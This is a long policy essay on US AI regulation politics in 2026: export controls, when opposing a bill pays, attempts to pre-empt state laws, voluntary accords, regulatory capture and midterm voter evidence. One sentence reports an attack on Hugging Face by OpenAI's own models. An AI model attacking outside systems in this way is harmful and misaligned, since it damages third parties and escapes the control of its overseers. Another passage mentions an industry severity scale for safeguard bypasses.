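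The voluntary system of 2 June looked less voluntary after companies saw Anthropic lose its best models. A person familiar with the export order told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now want to defy the White House. In late June, before the system's design was due, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default. The request was not based on a published standard, so other developers could not tell from it when their own models would need approval.

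Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and prompt warnings about serious bypasses. It also agreed to take part in the Treasury's clearinghouse. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The proposed scale is based on how much the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much work it leaves the attacker, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. If officials and companies had agreed on such a scale before June, they would at least have been debating the same question that Friday.

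Gizmodo reported that in October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Giving one office clear responsibility could prevent some of the confusion of June, when the Treasury, Commerce and the White House all dealt with Anthropic at once. But creating an office does not give it new legal powers, so to stop a release, Clayton would still need the developer's consent or an agency with statutory authority to do so.

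## What companies, politicians and critics gain or lose by opposing a measure

In June 2026, Anthropic could object to the Commerce Department's order only after it had taken effect. Opponents of a bill have more time and often defeat it, but they may regret doing so if legislators return with a harsher one. Legislators may also drop the subject or write a better bill.

### Three kinds of opponent

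Companies, politicians and supporters of regulation oppose bills for different reasons and take different risks.

| Opponent | Possible gains | Possible costs |
|---|---|---|
| A company that would have to comply | Lower costs, earlier releases, allies in the industry | Blame after an incident, no seat at the drafting, a stricter law later |
| A politician | Money, party support, credit for protecting growth | Blame after an incident, a damaged coalition with the other party |
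| A supporter of regulation who thinks the measure is bad | The public avoids a bad rule; a reputation as a careful judge | Years without any rule, a quarrel with allies, arguments that enemies of all regulation can reuse |

A company can spend money opposing a measure and still fail to stop it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) spoke against Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, at a hearing in March 2026. In May it asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast.

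*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains, so politicians care more about avoiding blame than earning credit. A legislator who helps prevent an AI disaster gets little thanks, because nobody sees the disaster, but one who blocked a safety bill is easy to blame after an accident. So is one whose bill drives an employer out of the state. Blame avoidance therefore favours not voting more than it favours either side. The tactics Weaver lists include keeping a subject off the agenda, passing the decision to someone else, finding a scapegoat, and joining the winning side once it is clear who will win. In September 2026, Speaker Johnson used the first two when he told the AI laboratories to slow themselves down and the House left for its recess. He also objected on the merits, arguing that a moratorium on AI development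 would end the United States' lead over China.

Supporters of regulation who oppose a particular bill have the most to gain from being selective. Public Knowledge's endorsement of the FRONTIER Act carried weight because the group had opposed the June 2026 draft. A safety group also criticized that draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The risk for such critics is that, in a close vote, their objection has the same effect as one from someone who wants no rules at all.

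### When opposing a bill pays

A simple rule can describe the choice. Opposing a bill costs c in money, effort and goodwill. The opponent succeeds with probability s and then avoids a loss of D. But with probability r, legislators respond to the defeat with a later law that costs the opponent W. Opposing pays when

c < s × (D − rW).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would lose 20 under a bill and that spending 5 would give it a 50% chance of defeating the bill. If the bill is defeated, there is a probability r that a later law will pass and cost the company 60. The expected gain from opposing the bill, before subtracting the 5 spent, is 0.5 × (20 − 60r), which is more than 5 only if r is below one in six. This gain is 7 if r is 0.1 and 1 if r is 0.3.

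The rule assumes that the bill will pass unless the company fights it. If the bill might fail anyway, s is only how much the company's opposition raises the chance of defeat. One company among fifty opponents may therefore have little reason to spend anything.

The timing of the later law also matters. If it arrives in four years and the company discounts the future at 10% a year, a cost of 60 counts as about 41 today, and the company gains by opposing the measure as long as r is below about 0.24. A politician who expects to leave office before the later law arrives may ignore it altogether.

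The strict law might also follow if the first bill passes. Suppose its chance is 30% if the bill is defeated and 20% if it passes, and that it would add a cost of 60 either way. Defeating the bill then raises the chance of the strict law by only 10 percentage points, an expected cost of 6, so the company should oppose the bill after all. The company's decision therefore depends on the earlier question of whether an early law prevents a rushed one.

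Politicians must also count the blame they would face for an incident, even if no law follows. If there is a 10% chance of an incident that voters connect with the defeated bill, and the blame would be a loss of 40, the politician's expected gain from defeating the bill falls by 4. Opposing the bill is then worthwhile only if r is below one in ten.

For a critic who supports regulation, D is the damage the bill would do to the public minus the harm it would prevent. If a bill does 20 of damage and prevents 12 of harm, D is 8. A critic who spends 5 for an even chance of stopping it gains only 4 on average, a net loss of 1, even if no later law follows. However, the next law may be better. If stopping the bill leaves a 30% chance of a later law with a net benefit of 30, W is −30, and opposing is worth 0.5 × (8 + 9), or 8.5, which is more than the 5 spent. The critic and the company can therefore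 oppose the same bill while wanting opposite things to happen next.

### Asking for amendments instead

An opponent can also offer to support the bill if the sponsors change it. Suppose bargaining costs the company 2 and has a 50% chance of reducing the bill's cost from 20 to 10. The company's expected loss is 2 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20, or 17. The table compares this with its other choices.

| Chance of a stricter law after a defeat (r) | Loss if it accepts the bill | Loss if it opposes | Loss if it supports the bill in return for amendments |
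|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 24 | 17 |

When bargaining is possible, opposing is best only if r is below one in fifteen. This result depends on the sponsors' willingness to make concessions, which comes partly from fear of a fight. If they know that r is above one in six, they know the company would hurt itself by fighting, so they can offer less. They can also offer less to a company that announces its support too early.

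Anthropic won several changes to SB 1047 by bargaining, but the White House refused to bargain over a Utah bill, HB 286, in February 2026. The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and protect children who use popular chatbots. In a letter to the majority leader of the state Senate, the White House called it "unfixable", Broadband Breakfast reports. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, withdrew the bill but plans to bring it back in the coming session, according to Keith, and by then he will sit in the chamber where it failed. The White House got the bill withdrawn with little effort, but its letter named no change that would satisfy the administration, so Fiefia has no reason to make concessions when he reintroduces it.

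### The attempt to bar state AI laws

The same rule applies to a measure that would loosen regulation, but here the industry wants the measure and supporters of regulation have to decide whether to fight it. In May 2025, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested a ban on state AI regulation at a hearing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. The House passed a ten-year ban later that month as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Legislators later changed the measure so that only states that held back from regulating AI could get certain subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

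Opponents of the ban on state AI laws had a great deal to lose, because it would have lasted a decade and Congress offered no federal protections in exchange. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led a majority of Republican governors in signing a letter against it. Parents who blamed online services for their children's deaths also asked senators to remove it.

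The ban's supporters made concessions only over the final weekend. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed to shorten the ban to five years and to exempt state laws on child safety and a Tennessee law against imitating musicians' voices, according to Inside Privacy. On Monday evening Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 after 4 a.m. the next day, 1 July.

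Cruz said the compromise would have passed easily if Blackburn had kept to it. It might have passed if he had offered it in May, though many governors objected to any ban, however short. The final margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the idea. Cruz himself voted to delete his provision, and Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media pointed out that it had looked likely to survive only hours earlier. Once the ban was certain to fail, senators could get only blame for supporting it, and Weaver expects politicians in that position to join the winning side. Cruz also found scapegoats, blaming China, Governor Newsom and a teachers' union leader, among others, without mentioning the Republican governors.

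The administration tried again five months later. In an executive order of 11 December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump said he wanted to secure American dominance in AI. The order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, a condition much like the one the Senate had deleted. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the order called for a proposed federal law to override state AI rules, with exceptions for child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI.

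In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission also asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat federal law as already overriding conflicting state laws like Colorado's, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no more power to override state law than the president. These measures can still discourage states, because even a weak lawsuit takes time and money to fight, and a legislature may not want to risk its broadband funds.

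In Congress, each version of the idea has been weaker than the last. The ten-year ban became a three-year freeze in the June 2026 draft, then a limit on three subjects in the July bill. Trahan's November version would leave stronger state laws in force. Those who fought the ban in 2025 have so far faced only weaker legislative proposals and executive measures of doubtful legal force, so by the rule's standard they gained from opposing it.

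The attempt to override state AI laws hurt the industry by turning Republican governors and family groups into opponents. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told NPR that Texas, Florida and Utah had led on holding AI companies accountable while Congress "fiddled under the influence of big tech lobbyists", according to WYSO. CCIA still estimates that overriding state laws would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends heavily on his assumptions about adoption and productivity.

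### Trump's refusal and the voluntary accord

By September 2026, some AI companies supported federal rules more openly than the president did. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules that month, and leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic supported letting independent watchdogs examine how companies develop AI. Trump was suspicious, and on 14 September he asked on Truth Social when industry leaders had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports. The executives may fear the technology more than the rules, or they may expect rules that will not bankrupt them.

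Trump's stance pleased people who think any slowing of AI helps China, but it also limited what he could do next. Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, explains that a politician who attacks a position finds it hard to compromise later without looking like a hypocrite. Some politicians deliberately limit themselves this way to force the other side to move towards them. Trump had called the danger a hoax, so signing a strict AI law would have been awkward for him.

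The White House Accord, which Trump's administration presented fifteen days after the post, avoided that problem. The signatories promised internal controls and outside auditors, but no law compels them to keep the promise. Trump could respond to public alarm without supporting a statute, and if a signatory causes a disaster, he can say the company broke its word. There is also a practical case for the accord, because its outside auditors are due by the end of December, whereas the FRONTIER Act would still need votes in both chambers, rules from the Commerce Department and licensed auditors.

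The companies' reasons for signing fit an economic theory of voluntary restraint. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) reason that citizens have to spend time and money to win a law, so companies can discourage them by voluntarily doing enough that a law would add little. Suppose a law would give the public safety worth 30, and campaigning for it would cost 10. If companies provide 21 without a law, the law would add only 9, so nobody campaigns. The public ends up with 21 instead of the 20 it would have had after the cost of campaigning, and the companies avoid the most expensive part of the law.

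This arrangement lasts only as long as the threat does. Suppose that two years later the public has lost interest, and reviving the campaign would cost 30. The companies could then cut their efforts from 21 to 5, because a law would add only 25, which is less than the campaign would cost. Had a statute been passed instead, it would still be providing 30.

Pollution data give the theory some support. Maxwell and colleagues found that American companies released less toxic waste when membership in conservation groups grew, which they took as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely. Researchers can measure chemical releases, but it is much harder for the public to tell whether an AI company's internal controls are worth 21 or 5. An outside auditor would help if it published its findings and did not depend on the company for its next contract.

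Innes and Sam (2008) list other reasons companies volunteer, drawn from research on pollution, including avoiding lawsuits and boycotts, getting fewer inspections, and encouraging stricter standards that raise competitors' costs. If the main motive for the accord was to prevent a law, compliance should be good in early 2027, while a new Congress is considering one, and should weaken if the bills fail. If the companies keep spending on controls after the threat has passed, that will be evidence that they had other reasons to value them.

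OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules is consistent with the dislike of separate state laws that Altman had expressed to Cruz. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, cited by Abiri, OpenAI also warned of a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake the United States by 2030. A national law would save the company the most trouble if it replaced the state laws. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models gave the company another reason to support national rules, since some new law had become more likely and OpenAI was better off helping to write it. Its reaction to a federal law that leaves stronger state laws in place would show more about its priorities than a general call for national rules.

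### Whether companies ask for rules to keep out competitors

Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to serve their own interests, for example by asking for rules that only they can afford to follow. David Sacks accuses Anthropic of this, saying it uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that would eliminate start-ups and open-source models. The dispute flared up again in August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). On a podcast Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker claimed to have heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this nonsense, and a second-hand remark is poor evidence in any case.

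Amodei replied that whether regulation helps large companies depends on its content. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, by exempting companies with low revenue or training spending. Sacks answered that any AI agency would become "a DMV for AI", referring to the American driver-licensing offices notorious for their queues. He argued that models would have to wait for approval, while Chinese developers faced no such delay.

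The exemptions work well for start-ups but less well for medium-sized companies. SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, for example, spares start-ups its main duties. But suppose compliance costs every covered developer $20 million a year. That would be about 0.03% of revenue for Anthropic, whose revenue reportedly reached an annual rate of $65 billion in the summer of 2026, and 4% for a company just above the threshold. Such a company is also more likely than a start-up to become a serious rival to the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act's tiers reduce this problem by reserving the most expensive duties for the largest companies.

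Open-weight models are a harder case for Amodei. No open-weight developer could comply with a law that required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for such models while addressing their particular risks. How much room a law leaves depends largely on how it defines those risks, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from a strict definition because it sells access to closed models.

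Kahn sides mostly with Amodei. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, which large chains probably find easier to follow. The comparison supports the idea that competition can survive regulation, but it is too reassuring for frontier AI. Only a few companies can afford to compete there, so losing one developer out of six could noticeably reduce competition, unlike losing one restaurant out of 3,000. Kahn also notes that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, but Sacks is worried about delays before release, which this point does not address.

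Sacks's charge covers only one form of capture. Tobacco companies achieved another in the 1960s, when they won a weak federal warning label. By that precedent, a mild national AI law that displaces state laws deserves as much suspicion as a strict one that burdens small rivals. Abiri thinks deregulation persists because technology companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians like simple stories. If self-interest can explain both why a company asks for rules and why it fights them, pointing to self-interest does little to show whether a particular rule is good.

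A company's willingness to support rules that hurt it more than its rivals is better evidence of its motives. Anthropic was still defending regulation in August, two months after the government had shut off its best models, which counts against the view that it sees regulation only as a weapon against others. But a clear statute might also protect Anthropic from another sudden order, so its interests and its stated principles both favor regulation here. Legislators can use the company's advice without deciding which motivates it, provided they ask smaller and open-weight developers how each clause would burden them.

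### Whether stricter measures follow a defeat

The rule depends heavily on r, the chance that a stricter law follows a defeat, which we can estimate only roughly from the record. Several defeats led to weaker measures. California's SB 53 was milder than the vetoed SB 1047, and the bomb-making offence that Congress adopted in 1999 was narrower than the ban it had left out in 1996. Connecticut's governor opposed an AI bill in 2024 but signed SB 5 two years later, so companies there escaped regulation only briefly, though the two bills may be too different to say which is stricter.

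The drug law of 1938 is the clearest example of the risk that opponents who delay a mild measure will face a stricter one. While manufacturers and others were still fighting over a milder reform, the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths led Congress to add a requirement to prove that drugs were safe. Even this case does not prove that the delay made the law stricter, because Congress might have added the requirement after the deaths even if a milder bill had passed in 1935.

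The FRONTIER Act may become a second example. Republican leaders let the July version wait until after the elections, and Trahan's new one is stricter. Democrats had little reason to hurry because, as Weaver's 2013 essay explains, a party that expects a better bargaining position after the next election loses something by settling earlier. NPR reported in September that Democrats in Congress seemed ready to wait.

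Cruz has also changed his position. Sixteen months after he proposed the ban on state laws, he was working with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar to revise an AI safety bill from 2023. WLRN, citing Politico's unnamed sources, reports that drafts would make AI companies legally responsible for reducing the harm their models do. The attack on Hugging Face probably contributed more to this change than the defeat of his ban did.

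In most of these cases, an accident or an election revived the subject. Opponents can therefore estimate r by multiplying the chance of such a shock by the chance that it produces a stricter law. If the chances are 30% and 50%, r is 0.15, and the company in the invented example should still oppose the bill. If the chance of a shock rises to 40%, r is 0.2, and the company should not oppose it. Few companies can forecast an AI disaster accurately enough to tell a 30% chance from a 40% chance, which is another reason to try for amendments first.

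Researchers could learn more about whether defeating a bill leads to a stricter law later by studying the roughly 1,000 state AI bills that failed in 2025, by CCIA's count. They could compare states where a bill narrowly failed with states where a similar one narrowly passed, and track new laws on the same subject for several years. If stricter laws were equally common in both groups, companies would have little reason to fear that defeating a bill would bring a stricter one.

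For a federal law, r is lower than one would expect from the new Democratic majorities. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and by Lau and colleagues' figures, Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to override him. He cannot veto state laws. A company that helps defeat a federal bill may therefore avoid a stricter federal law for two years, but it also loses the limits the bill would have placed on what states can do in the meantime.

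## What voters reward: polls, experiments and the 2026 elections

Politicians considering opposing an AI rule have to guess how voters will react. Weaver's theory of blame avoidance predicts that voters will give them little credit for preventing a disaster. Research on floods and storms supports that prediction, and the 2026 elections are a first, much messier test for AI.

### Flood defences and relief cheques

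Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes in about 3,000 American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparation, such as flood defences. In simplified form, they estimated the vote share of the president's party in each county as

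county effect + year effect + β<sub>1</sub> × damage + β<sub>2</sub> × relief + β<sub>3</sub> × preparation + β<sub>4</sub> × previous vote share.

The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, and the year effect removes national swings. The model uses the natural logarithm of one plus spending per person, in dollars, over the three years before the election.

In a fuller version of this model, the coefficient on relief spending, β<sub>2</sub>, was 0.454 (standard error 0.133). A president who raised relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person could therefore expect to gain 0.454 × ln(11/2), or about 0.77 percentage points. The coefficient on preparation spending, β<sub>3</sub>, was −0.136 (standard error 0.104), so voters did not measurably reward preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of preparation prevented about $7 of damage within one election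 cycle and $15 over its lifetime. The government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparation.

These results are observational. Presidents sent more relief to counties that had already supported them, and controlling for the previous vote only partly corrects for this. If a president also favoured counties that were moving towards his party, the estimated effect of relief is too high.

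The study also tested why voters ignore preparation. Projects that began and ended within one president's term earned no votes either, so voters crediting the wrong president for longer projects does not seem to explain the result. Larger projects did no better than small ones. Relief won votes only when the government paid individuals directly, not when it funded collective relief such as clearing debris.

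This last finding limits how far the study applies to AI. A law passed after an AI incident gives voters no direct payment, so they might ignore it as they ignored debris removal. The study supports the claim that politicians gain little from prevention more strongly than the claim that they gain from passing a law after an incident.

Prevention can become popular for a while after a shocking event. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, although experts had already been warning about the state's levees before the storm. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named flood defences as one of their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters put them first. The questions differ, but the drop is large enough to suggest that interest faded. Legislators who want credit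 for preventing a disaster therefore have a reason to act quickly when one has just happened.

Voters also notice a bungled response. The government paid out more than $94.8 billion in relief after Hurricane Katrina, but the president's party still lost heavily in the next two elections. Healy and Malhotra suspect that voters remembered the chaotic first days better than the money. A visible order to shut down an AI model might win votes, but it could lose them if it also cut off hospitals that use the model.

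### What people tell pollsters about AI

Most Americans say they want AI regulated. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. In results published the following April, 58% said not far enough and 21% said too far. Gallup asked 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even if that means fewer rules. 80% chose keeping the rules and 9% chose faster development.

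The difference between Pew's 58% and Gallup's 80% doesn't show that mentioning a tradeoff raised support, because the two polls asked different questions. Pew asked about a worry, while Gallup asked people to choose a policy, and "keeping" rules may sound less drastic than adding them. Gallup also asked about slower progress without asking whether people would accept it if China took the lead, which is how opponents usually put the argument.

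Questions about jobs raise a similar problem. Morning Consult's *Voter Attitudes on AI Headed into 2026* (2025) surveyed 1,800 registered voters online from 16 to 18 December 2025 and found that 73% wanted data centre projects to use American-made materials to create as many jobs as possible. The Alliance for American Manufacturing, which has an interest in that answer, published the results. Respondents could agree and still not want a data centre nearby, because the question presupposes that the centres will be built.

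In an August 2026 survey of a national sample of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centres in their own communities, as did 52% of Republicans, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), which the researchers wrote themselves. When people explained their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers.

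Hearing a lot about AI also does not necessarily mean that voters will base their vote on it. In a June 2026 survey of 1,033 registered voters, Narrative Strategies (2026) found that 48% had recently seen, read or heard a lot about AI, compared with 36% for health care costs. But in an October NBC poll, only 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

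### How an experiment could help

These polls can't show how many votes a candidate would win or lose by taking a position on AI, because none of them randomly varied the position. A survey experiment could do this by describing a fictional candidate to a large group of voters. A random half would read that the candidate wants outside testing of frontier models, and the other half that the candidate opposes it. With everything else the same, any difference in support beyond chance would come from the position on testing. Researchers could also add a sentence about China, jobs or electricity bills to some descriptions to measure how much each argument changes the result.

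A three-point effect would decide many close elections, but the experiment would need a large sample to detect it. Suppose 1,000 people read about a candidate who wants testing and 53% support that candidate, while another 1,000 read about a candidate who opposes testing and 50% support that one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.4 to 7.4 points, so the researchers could not rule out that the position made no difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point effect, they would need about 4,400 people in each group.

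Such an experiment would probably overstate the effect in a real campaign, because every participant reads the candidate's position on AI testing, while many real voters never learn it. Naming the candidate's party would make the experiment more realistic, since some voters would support their own party whatever its position on AI.

### The rival committees

Two networks of political committees tried to make AI policy matter in the 2026 elections. They work mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants light national rules instead of separate state laws. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) puts its funds at $125 million, from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen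 and Ben Horowitz. The group supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

Public First supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Scripps News reports that the group's political arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The contest was therefore partly between rival AI companies and their investors, and both sides had a commercial interest in the rules Congress writes.

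| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light national rules instead of state laws | Stricter oversight |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| New York's 12th district primary | Over $8 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

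The totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which also reports that many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats. This makes its 85% win rate look more impressive than it is. As a hypothetical example, if 40 of the 48 candidates each had a 98% chance of winning and the other eight each had a 25% chance, about 41 would be expected to win without the committee's help.

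Most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites *WIRED*. They included Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, each of whom had received more than $500,000 in support. In South Carolina, American Mission and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million backing the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

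Public First's record was also mixed. It helped elect two authors of state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, but several Republicans it supported lost. UA.News reports that Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group critical of the industry, spent over $1 million on campaigns against Flint and Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and both lost.

Both networks concentrated on primaries, in which a party's own voters choose its candidate. Turnout is lower in primaries, and advertising can make an unknown candidate familiar. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) relays *The Intercept*'s analysis of records up to late October, which found that the networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. *The Intercept*'s reporter thought the industry had pulled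 back after seeing how the public felt about AI and data centres.

Candidates did not always share the views of the committees that supported them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House races, also won, and he wants federal "guardrails". It would be a mistake to count both victories as wins for deregulation.

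### Alex Bores's primary

The most expensive fight between the networks took place in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, was running for Congress on AI safety. On 23 June he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, with about 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

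Leading the Future had spent more than $8 million against Bores, the only candidate it had opposed by then. Groups that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting him. Lasher had at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so the known outside money on the two sides was roughly equal. Lasher also had the endorsements of the governor and the retiring congressman.

The effect of the attacks is unclear. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi put Bores's chance of winning at 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, and at 31% on the day before the vote. Polls had him nine points behind in April and within four points in May. The attacks may have made him better known and brought him donations, or he may have gained for other reasons and would have won without them.

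The primary was also a poor test of whether voters wanted AI regulated. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores over his past job at the data company Palantir, not over the RAISE Act. Lasher supported a national moratorium on building data centres and said he would not take his cues from either side's AI companies, so Democrats could choose him and still expect him to vote for strict rules.

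Leading the Future lost some support because of the race. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. The committee may have hoped to frighten other politicians away from the subject, but it also drew more opponents.

### The November results

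On 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and they will hold the Senate by 56 to 44. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also gained six governorships for a total of 30, their first majority of governorships since 2011. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken a hard line against data centres.

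The most quoted evidence that AI mattered is an NBC exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 56% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress (23%) or a "major" factor in it (33%). In the same poll, 76% opposed a new data centre in their community. NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of NBC's respondents thought AI would do society more harm than good.

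Accounts differ on what the 56% refers to. Reason, like Nazzaro and Frazin, describes a question about data centres, while Crowell & Moring describes one about "AI and data centers". The difference matters because a voter angry about an electricity bill might have answered yes to a question about data centres without having heard of a frontier model.

The 56% is also compatible with the 3% in NBC's October poll, because a voter can name only one most important issue but can call several issues crucial. An issue may also feel important to voters without changing how they vote. Suppose that 56 of every 100 voters call data centres a major factor, but 53 of them would have voted the same way anyway. If two of the other three switch from Republican to Democrat and one switches the other way, the Democrats' lead grows by two points.

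CBS interviews point to this second possibility, at least for Republicans. Most Republicans did not want a data centre near them, yet they still voted mainly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most opponents of data centres overall backed Democrats. But Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres, so opposition and voting Democratic would be linked even if nobody had switched their vote.

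In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Opposition was still linked to planning to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. That is better evidence than the raw exit poll, but it does not establish which came first. Some people may have chosen a Democrat because of data centres, while others may have liked the Democrat first and adopted the candidate's view.

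Data on campaign advertising point the other way. Reason cites an analysis posted on X which found that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason's writer suggests that Democrats could no longer stand out on the issue because Republicans had also turned against data centres by then. Candidates in difficult races may also have used the issue more, and done worse because of the race rather than the advertisements. A raw comparison of results cannot separate these explanations.

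Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", then announced a halt to new data centre permits as opposition grew. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the halt a pause "in name only", and Abbott lost the election. Voters may have distrusted his change of position, but Republicans lost almost every statewide race in Texas, so he might have lost whatever he had done about data centres.

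Republicans had many problems besides AI. CBS News (2026) found that most voters thought Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy, his immigration enforcement had gone too far and his military action against Iran was wrong. Most also said inflation had caused them hardship. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. If AI added a point or two to the Democrats' margin, the national results alone could not show it.

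An exit poll of voters in battleground areas found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Hart Research conducted the poll for Climate Power, a group that campaigns on the subject. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures which party voters prefer on one issue, so it does not show that the issue moved the vote by 21 points.

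### Data centres on the ballot

Local ballot measures avoid one of these difficulties because voters decide only on data centres. Talking Points Memo reports that voters approved 40 of 41 measures in November, including bans in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. Reason counts two defeats among the 41, and NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions. The outlets may have used different counting rules. For example, Talking Points Memo's examples include a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage.

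By any of these counts, opponents of data centres won nearly everywhere they got a vote. They probably chose favourable places, because a group needs local anger to put a measure on the ballot. But this selection probably doesn't explain the whole result, since 76% of voters nationally told NBC they would oppose a data centre in their community.

The measures are much weaker evidence of what voters think about AI policy. A town that bans a data centre avoids its noise and water use, and residents can still use chatbots that run elsewhere. A federal law that delays new models might require those residents to give up something they use, and their vote on zoning does not show whether they would support it.

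Cost was already an issue before the public argument about AI safety grew louder. AP's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reports that electricity prices were a main issue in the November 2025 state elections in New Jersey and Virginia. In Georgia, Democrats unseated two Republicans on the commission that regulates utilities, after the average household bill from the state's main power company had risen to $175 a month. This fits the findings of Healy and Malhotra on disasters, because a rising bill is a visible, personal loss, while voters can easily overlook preventive work such as testing a model before release.

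### Whether opposing regulation costs votes

Candidates who openly welcomed data centres in 2026 probably lost some votes. Majorities in both parties opposed having one nearby, many voters called the subject important, and local measures passed almost everywhere. Nobody has shown how many votes these candidates lost, and the number may have been small in most races.

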